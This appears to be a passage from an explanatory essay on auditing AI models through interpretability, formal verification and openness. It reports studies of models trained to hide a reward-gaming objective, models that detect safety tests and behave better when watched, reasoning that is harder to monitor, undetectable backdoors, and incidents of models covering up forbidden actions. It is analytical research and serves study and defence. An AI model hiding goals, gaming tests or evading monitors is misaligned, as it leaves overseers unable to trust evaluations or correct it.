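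One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers found a tiny circuit that did this. Two units near the beginning of the network detected the opening mark and its type, and a later part copied the type from that mark to the end of the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit.

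For simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. These circuits come closest to the exclusive-or example, because a person can follow the whole mechanism and check that nothing else is needed. But such models take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and nobody has trained a competitive chatbot this way. Much of what the models do also remains unexplained.

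Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made circuit tracing less laborious by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons, without training a dictionary first. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. The researchers also repeated the Dallas example and found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state.

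### Can people read single neurons?

If neurons are readable, an auditor can study the model itself instead of an approximation. Most interpretability researchers used to think neurons weren't readable. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

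Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition, but the essay argues that researchers had misread it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) explains that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

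Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90 percent had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

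Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated uses because new uses develop from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might miss the connection. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the 90 percent figure hard to test, because a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

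Goodfire then reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time in a comparison with random text. The team accepts that some neurons do mix concepts.

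Those results are impressive, but good average accuracy isn't enough for an audit. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, and its description gives the right prediction 95 percent of the time whether it fires or not. In 10,000 passages, the description would correctly predict 95 of the 100 firings and miss five. It would also wrongly predict 495 firings, so only 16 percent of its positive predictions would be right. A condition that sets off a backdoor is an unusual input, and could easily be among the five the description misses. Similarly, a backdoor that activates once in a million passages has almost no effect on the model's average loss, so the activations that researchers discard could include the ones involved in the backdoor.

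A post on Anthropic's blog the following month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supported part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but the neuron added the name John in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

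The John neuron shows why the two sides can disagree about the same network. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use different tests for whether a neuron has a single meaning, such as whether it responds to similar inputs, whether it has one effect, or whether a short description fits. The John neuron has one effect but responds to dissimilar inputs, so it passes one test and fails another.

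Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a reader could still make sense of them, but nobody could identify a single neuron that stored the fact.

Critics cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* think Cammarata promises too much. Stanford researcher Chris Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because someone can know the name of every variable in a program and still have no idea what the program will do.

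Larger models may also be harder to read even if each neuron is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for each word fragment so that its loss rose by no more than 2.9 percent. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons, or 37.9 percent of its total, while the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5 percent.

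By those figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 220,000 hours to describe them all, slightly longer than it would take to read the Linux kernel carefully. AI agents can do most of this work, as they now do for source code. Understanding how 286,000 neurons interact each time the model processes a word fragment is harder.

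Linda Linsefors takes a position between the two sides. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) argues that models pack many concepts together in the shared channel that carries information between layers, but not in the neurons, because superposition there as well would create too much noise.

This packing makes the weights hard to read even for someone with a perfect list of concepts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two unrelated concepts can appear strongly connected just because they overlap in the shared channel. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of word fragments. If researchers could identify the accidental connections, they could delete them and read the rest. But a dormant backdoor may also look like a strong connection that ordinary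 text never uses, so an auditor can't safely ignore unused connections.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The best way to test whether these methods help an auditor is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not reveal when asked, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective.

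The hidden objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model learned to write answers that reward models would supposedly score highly, even if this made the answers worse for the user. It also exploited preferences described in the documents that it had never been trained to exploit.

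Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mix of sparse dictionaries, searches of the data, and conversations designed to elicit the objective from the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This suggests that inside access helps, but it is a very small experiment. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained the invented documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have learned from the weights alone. Companies that release open-weight models usually keep their training data secret.

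Later research used many more models and replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and measured how often it found the behaviour. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generated varied prompts and collected the model's answers. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, because it also had to decide when to use them and what their results meant.

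Comparing two versions of a model makes the search easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours from the weights. Developers of open-weight models often publish a version from before the final stages of training, so outsiders could try this on real products. But a dishonest developer could add a backdoor before saving that earlier version. Both versions would then contain it, and the comparison might show nothing unusual.

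Shone and Dunlap also gave an example of something that the weights can reveal but ordinary tests can miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped to show how it was hidden. Someone who only asked the model questions might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone, and anyone can try to restore it in an open-weight model.

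Looking inside the network gave a smaller advantage on simpler tasks, such as detecting harmful text. Neurons that the researchers chose by their apparent meaning generally detected it better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

### When a model recognises a test

Auditors have more reason to look inside a model because tests from outside reveal little about its normal behaviour if it can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engine software passed its emissions tests by detecting them and behaving differently. A language model can recognise tests without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with no history or a conveniently incriminating file.

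OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers the testers expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

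A model may detect signs of a test without changing its behaviour. But suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves in one of every 100 tasks on average. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, its chance of getting through them all without misbehaving would be about 0.004 percent. If it recognised 96 percent of them, that chance would be 67 percent. Running more tests would help, but only if the model still failed to recognise 4 percent of them.

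Testers can also read the text in which a model plans its answer, and for now this text often reveals that the model suspects a test. They may not be able to rely on this for long. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

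Somebody with the weights can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a technique that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words at each moment, including ones that never appear in its answer. If the idea of a test is among them, the testers know to distrust the result. But the researchers also say that these concepts sit on top of much more automatic processing, where the technique wouldn't reveal a learned habit.

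A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and run the test again. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. This is like disabling the part of Volkswagen's software that recognised the official test, then measuring the exhaust on the same rollers. The method requires access to the model's internals. Some doubt remains, because the researchers may suppress only part of the representation or disturb something else in the model.

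### How reliable could this become?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a medical scan for AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he imagined examiners checking a new model for a tendency to lie or seek power, for flaws in its safeguards, and for its general strengths and weaknesses. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He worried that AI would become extremely powerful before interpretability reached that point, and thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems work.

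Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to some of these hopes the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda doubted that any current approach would lead to a highly reliable method. Every method leaves part of the network unexplained, and researchers can't easily tell whether that part is harmless. It might contain the computation behind a model's deception. But Nanda thought that testing a model from outside had serious problems too, and recommended combining it with interpretability so that a model would have to get past several imperfect checks.

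Amodei and Nanda disagree more about how much assurance to expect from interpretability than about what to do. Nanda doesn't deny that interpretability can find problems, and it can be useful even if it misses some, just as a medical scan is useful even though it misses some tumours. Even meeting Amodei's goal of detecting most problems would fall well short of a guarantee, because a model could still pass with a problem that went undetected.

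Since then, both companies' researchers have given more attention to practical uses. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had made a similar change, from mainly trying to understand networks' mechanisms completely to concentrating on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Part of that work is investigating incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. In each case, the investigators know what the model did and need to explain that one event, which is much easier than ruling out every harmful thing the model might do.

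## Can proof give the guarantee that reading cannot?

Someone who inspects a program or a set of weights and finds nothing wrong may have missed a fault. A proof can give a stronger guarantee because it covers every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. In formal verification, people write the proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. This method has produced some very reliable software. But a proof establishes only the properties stated in its specification, and even modest proofs are hard to find for neural networks.

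### What no checker can do

Kroll and colleagues used Rice's theorem, from 1953, in their case against relying on disclosure. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

The proof uses an older result by Alan Turing, that no program can always tell whether other programs will finish or run for ever. If somebody had written such a program, H, they could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D receives its own text, it therefore runs for ever if it would finish, and finishes if it would run for ever. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

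Suppose somebody had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program for an infusion pump would ever deliver an overdose. To find out whether a program P finishes on an input i, they could write pump software that first runs P on i, without delivering anything, and then delivers an overdose. This software delivers an overdose exactly when P finishes on i, so they could use the checker to solve Turing's problem. The same argument works for any other behaviour.

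The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always returns an answer and is always right. A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be useful, and people can still prove properties of a particular program. Programmers can also supply a proof with their code, so the checker only has to verify the proof.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state they can be in. But a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, so NASA used Spin on simplified models of Toyota's software.

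### A proof about the pump

The imaginary pump might decide whether to deliver a dose like this:

```
if total + dose <= max:
    total = total + dose
    deliver(dose)
```

Suppose `total` starts at zero and doses are never negative. A programmer might try to prove that `total` never exceeds `max`. This is true at the start. If it is true before a dose, it is still true afterwards, because the program changes `total` only when the new value is at most `max`. So it is true after any number of doses. The argument has two steps and covers infinitely many sequences of doses.

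The proof doesn't protect the patient, though. If the sum is too large for eight bytes, it wraps round to a negative number, which is below `max`. `total` then stays below `max`, as the programmer proved, but the pump delivers an enormous dose.

The specification should have covered the drug delivered, not the number in memory. To prove that the doses delivered never add up to more than `max`, the programmer must also prove that `total` always equals the amount delivered. That proof fails at the addition because the sum might wrap round, which is how the programmer finds the bug. Changing the test to `dose <= max - total` fixes it. Since `total` is between zero and `max`, the subtraction can't wrap round. Any dose that passes the test keeps the sum at or below `max`, so the addition can't wrap round either.

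### A kernel with a proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating system kernel that keeps the other programs on a machine from interfering with one another. The research group that verified it gives these figures for the first complete proof, in 2009, in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Code in the language C | 8,700 lines |
| C code that the proof covered | 7,500 lines |
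| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Work, including design and programming | About 25 person-years |
| Bugs found in the C code | 160, of which 144 came to light during verification |

Much of the work went into new research and tools, so the group thought it could repeat the whole job in under 10 person-years. At that rate, even if effort grew only in proportion to the amount of code, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years.

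The main theorem is that the C code does exactly what the specification describes. This rules out many common mistakes, such as writing past the end of an area of memory. For some processors, another proof shows that the binary matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler and Thompson's attack would fail. Further proofs show that the kernel stops programs from changing data without permission or learning one another's secrets.

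seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these theorems. The processor must work as documented. Several hundred lines of hand-written machine instructions and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and people still have to check these by reading them. Devices that can write directly to memory must not misbehave. The secrecy proof does not cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

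The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. People have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. This is the project's own count, but the contrast is striking because the same project produced both.

### Where verified systems fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three other verified systems. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service can keep running if one fails. The computers have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or out of order. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program.

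The team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none. But they did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A user could hide an extra command in the name of the item they requested |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
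| Specification | 2 | One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |

Several of the bugs came from false assumptions. One system's designers assumed that the network would deliver every message exactly once, but the code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

These were research prototypes, and three systems are a small sample. Still, most of the bugs were in the few hundred lines at the edge of each proof, while each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines. Proved software still needs readers, but they can focus on the code at those edges. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for this code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

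### Seventeen million lines that nobody needs to read

A long proof is as hard to read as a long program. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

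Yet the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. They had four reasons, which they set out in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully examined.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same file of elementary logical steps.
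3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

Lean's own checker is a relatively small program called the kernel. If the kernel works correctly, it doesn't matter who wrote a proof or whether anybody understands it. Checking is also quick. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

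The kernel can have bugs too. During 2026 people used AI models to find a series of bugs in Lean's checkers, and some worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had seen no AI do this unless asked, but thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proved correct. Under his supervision, Anthropic's model Claude wrote such a checker and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent.

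De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a compiler bug could still break this checker. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into a second language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. This is similar to Wheeler's idea of checking one compiler with another.

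Publication helped here because anyone with a powerful enough computer could check the proof without asking Alpöge. They also didn't need to be good at reading proofs, whereas publishing a program's source code makes it safer only if competent people read it.

### What should the theorem say?

Even when a computer checks a proof, somebody still has to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's whole numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

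Other statements are much longer. A reader checking a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions. And when OpenAI published 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code, the code for around 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

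In mathematics, a mistake in a theorem's statement often makes it false, so people discover the mistake when they can't prove the theorem. The typical mistake in a safety specification is to leave out a danger. That makes the specification easier to satisfy, so the proof succeeds despite the mistake, as it did for the pump's first specification.

Mathematicians also agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but there is much less agreement about what a car's engine software should be forbidden to do. A regulator might require the software to control emissions the same way on the road as on a test stand. But the law allows carmakers to relax those controls to protect the engine, so the specification would need a list of exceptions, and a company like Volkswagen could try to fit its cheat into one of them. If the specification instead limited the emissions themselves, the proof would need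 a mathematical model of the engine, the filter and the weather.

### Proofs of software written by AI

Until recently, few companies could afford formal verification. The makers of seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The blogger wrote a decompression program in Lean and had language models prove four facts about a table it builds, such as that the table is always the right size. The proofs took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

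The models had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished program was ten times slower than the standard one. When the author tried to verify fast machine-level code instead, he and the models succeeded only with tiny functions.

Companies are also trying this on code already in use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated cryptographic software into Lean, had AI systems write the proofs, and checked them in Lean. Larger systems may be harder to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a typical theorem about seL4 that language models failed to prove, even after several attempts to correct their errors.

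An AI-written proof has the same limits as any other. Ten AI agents produced lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that decompressing any compressed data of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author asked another AI agent to attack lean-zip. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside that code.

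One was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes of data, that code reserved n + 24 bytes. If a malicious file made n equal to 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved. The proof was correct, but the program it covered ran on this supporting code, which contained the same mistake as `sumstore`.

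### From programs to networks

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a single forward pass. The pass is a fixed list of simple calculations, so it always finishes, and a computer can in principle decide whether any input in a given range would make the output exceed a limit. A chatbot repeats the forward pass many times, but this process also always finishes if its answers have a maximum length.

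The simplest method is to calculate the range of each unit in turn. In the exclusive-or network, h1 is max(0, x + y), h2 is max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is h1 − 2 × h2. If both inputs are between 0 and 1, then h1 is between 0 and 2, and h2 is between 0 and 1. The output must therefore be between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This is correct but not very informative. The output could reach −2 only if h1 were 0 while h2 was 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same sum. To get the exact range, we can consider two cases, writing s for x + y:

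- If s is at most 1, h2 is 0 and the output is s, which is between 0 and 1.
- If s is at least 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is also between 0 and 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1. But each unit of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may need 2^n cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Once someone has found an input that breaks a rule, confirming that it does is easy. But every known method for finding such an input, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. A fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

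The worst case doesn't always occur. Katz and colleagues examined 45 experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 units, which makes about 10^90 cases, but their method could ignore most of them. They proved, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. This rule is easy to state because the network has only five inputs, and each represents something people understand, such as the other aircraft's speed.

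Newer tools often avoid splitting by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. In the exclusive-or network, h1 is simply s. The unit h2 bends at s = 1, but it is never below (s − 1)/2 or above s/2. The output, s − 2 × h2, is therefore at least s − s = 0 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1. These bounds are the exact range, found without splitting. In bigger networks the gaps between the lines and the units' actual outputs add up, so the tools also have to split some units into cases.

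### How large a network can people verify?

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that the entrants faced, which included these:

| Network | Number of weights | What the tools had to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state |
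| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The predicted remaining life stays within an expected range |
| Electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The network's plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image recognition with VGG16 | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

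Researchers and companies, including some of the entrants, proposed these problems, and a tool could run out of time on any of them. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since a large network can be manageable if only a few pixels may change. The transformer row is the most relevant to language models, because transformers are the type of network behind chatbots. The designers kept these networks small because transformers are hard to verify. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion weights, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

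Even a successful proof may not apply exactly to the network as it runs. Many of the tools assume perfect arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to introduce special rules for inputs so close to the limit that rounding could decide whether they broke the specification.

Most of the image problems also don't require a definition of the right answer. A proof that a label stays the same when a few pixels change would hold even if the label were wrong. For a language model, an equivalent range of harmless changes is hard to define, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

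### Using explanations to shorten proofs

If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to avoid checking most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues explored this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by training small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can establish the network's exact accuracy by trying them all, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this.

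The researchers found that the networks paid most attention to the largest number and copied it to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately, which takes far fewer calculations than trying every combination. They tested 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations let the proofs guarantee higher accuracy.

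This gives interpretability researchers a strict test of their explanations, because even a plausible explanation won't produce a useful proof if it leaves too much out. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the test to networks that had learned an algebra problem. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee.

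The main difficulty is the small part of each calculation that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a network's output contains 1,000 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they behave like random noise, they will usually add up to less than 1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every term is 0.01 and they add up to 10. If the right answer normally scores 2 higher than any other, the proof fails even though the network almost always gets the answer right. The problem gets worse as errors pass from layer to layer.

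These proofs also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 99.9 percent accuracy on 16.8 million inputs would allow almost 17,000 wrong answers, and a single wrong answer is enough for a backdoor.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to check what an AI system does and leave its inner workings unexplained. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a group that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

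- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls the infusion pump, the world model would describe how quickly patients absorb and break down the drug. The specification might set a maximum concentration in the blood. The verifier would have to prove that the AI's doses never push the concentration above that limit, or that the chance of this happening is below, say, one in a million. The AI could be a network that nobody understands, and it could write the proof itself, because a proof can be checked without trusting its author, as in Lean.

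The obvious objection is that people don't know how to specify harm in general. A chatbot's explanation of a poison might help a doctor or a murderer, and whether it causes harm depends on what the reader does next. A specification that forbade every answer somebody could misuse would also forbid most answers about chemistry.

The world model is just as difficult. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model something as complicated as the human body well enough to prove strong claims about what will harm it. A small chance of error in the model can also greatly weaken the guarantee. If the pump's model has a 1 percent chance of leaving out something important, such as the effect of kidney disease, a proof that overdoses happen less than once in a million times can't by itself show that the total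 risk is below about 1 percent.

Supporters can reply that an imperfect specification is better than none, and that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider less ambitious versions of each part useful. The reply is convincing for a system with a narrow job, such as running a power grid within known physical limits. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, because the ways it can do harm vary widely with the people who use it.

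### Backdoors that no inspector can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An inspector with all the weights and the training data could do no better than guess whether the network had a backdoor. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

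If the assumption holds, neither better interpretability methods nor verification can solve the problem for these networks. A tool that could quickly prove that the honest networks were free of the backdoor would also distinguish them from the dishonest ones, which the theorem rules out.

The same researchers proved a broader result about inspectors who can run a model but not see its weights. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model in such a way that these inspectors can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

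The theorem about inspectors with full access covers only some simple networks, in which training adjusts just part of the weights. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the ordinary way. The theorem also shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Auditors have found many of the hidden behaviours that researchers deliberately put into language models, and nobody has deliberately hidden the faults that arise by accident.

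Verifiable training would help against a developer who tampers with the weights, because an auditor could confirm that the weights came from the published data and procedure. But a developer can also plant a backdoor through the training data, and Zingg and colleagues note that this often takes only a few documents.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for certain problems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

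A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a model has learned to multiply any input by a fixed number a, where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The model is right for 99 percent of inputs, but a backdoor may make it wrong for the input x that matters to the user. Instead of asking about x, the user picks a random number r, asks the model about r and about x + r, and subtracts the first answer from the second. If both answers are right, the result is

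a(x + r) − ar = ax

which is what the user wanted to know. Each question on its own is a random number, so it has only a 1 percent chance of hitting an input that the model gets wrong. The result is therefore right at least 98 percent of the time, whatever x is. By repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result, the user can make an error extremely unlikely.

This would work just as well on a closed model, because the user doesn't need the weights. But the user has to know that the right answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, even if they don't know the number a. Nobody knows of such a pattern in the right decisions about benefit applications, or in good answers to a chatbot's users.

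### Source code can hide things too

Publishing source code doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is detectable either. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but people can't understand it. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can hide everything about every program. But Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) that a weaker form is possible if certain mathematical problems are hard. With this form, if two programs of the same size always give the same results, no efficient algorithm can tell which one the obfuscated code came from.

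Other cryptographers had already proved that this form of obfuscation can hide whether a program treats one secret input differently from the rest. So a program that anyone can read could contain a backdoor that no reader would ever find, however skilled they were and however long they looked. The known methods of obfuscating programs this way are far too slow for ordinary software.

In practice, readers of source code can protect themselves by rejecting code they can't understand. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software excludes deliberately obfuscated code. Inspectors of neural networks can't adopt the same rule, because the weights of honestly trained networks are hard to understand too.

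## Can openness stand in for a regulator of AI models?

People can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, but anyone who downloads them can run the model, test it, experiment on its internals and change it. Advocates of open models argue that many people doing this will make AI safer than a few companies and a regulator could.

### Scrutiny and power

In a July 2024 letter, when Meta released a new set of Llama models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would cause less unintentional harm because more people could examine and improve them, TIME reported. "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote. For deliberate misuse, he instead expected governments and companies with a lot of computing power to use their own AI to stop criminals who had less.

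A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a blog post, he cited the risks of superintelligence and said Meta would have to choose carefully what to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In August 2026, he returned to the subject in an essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, and the company began releasing open models again.

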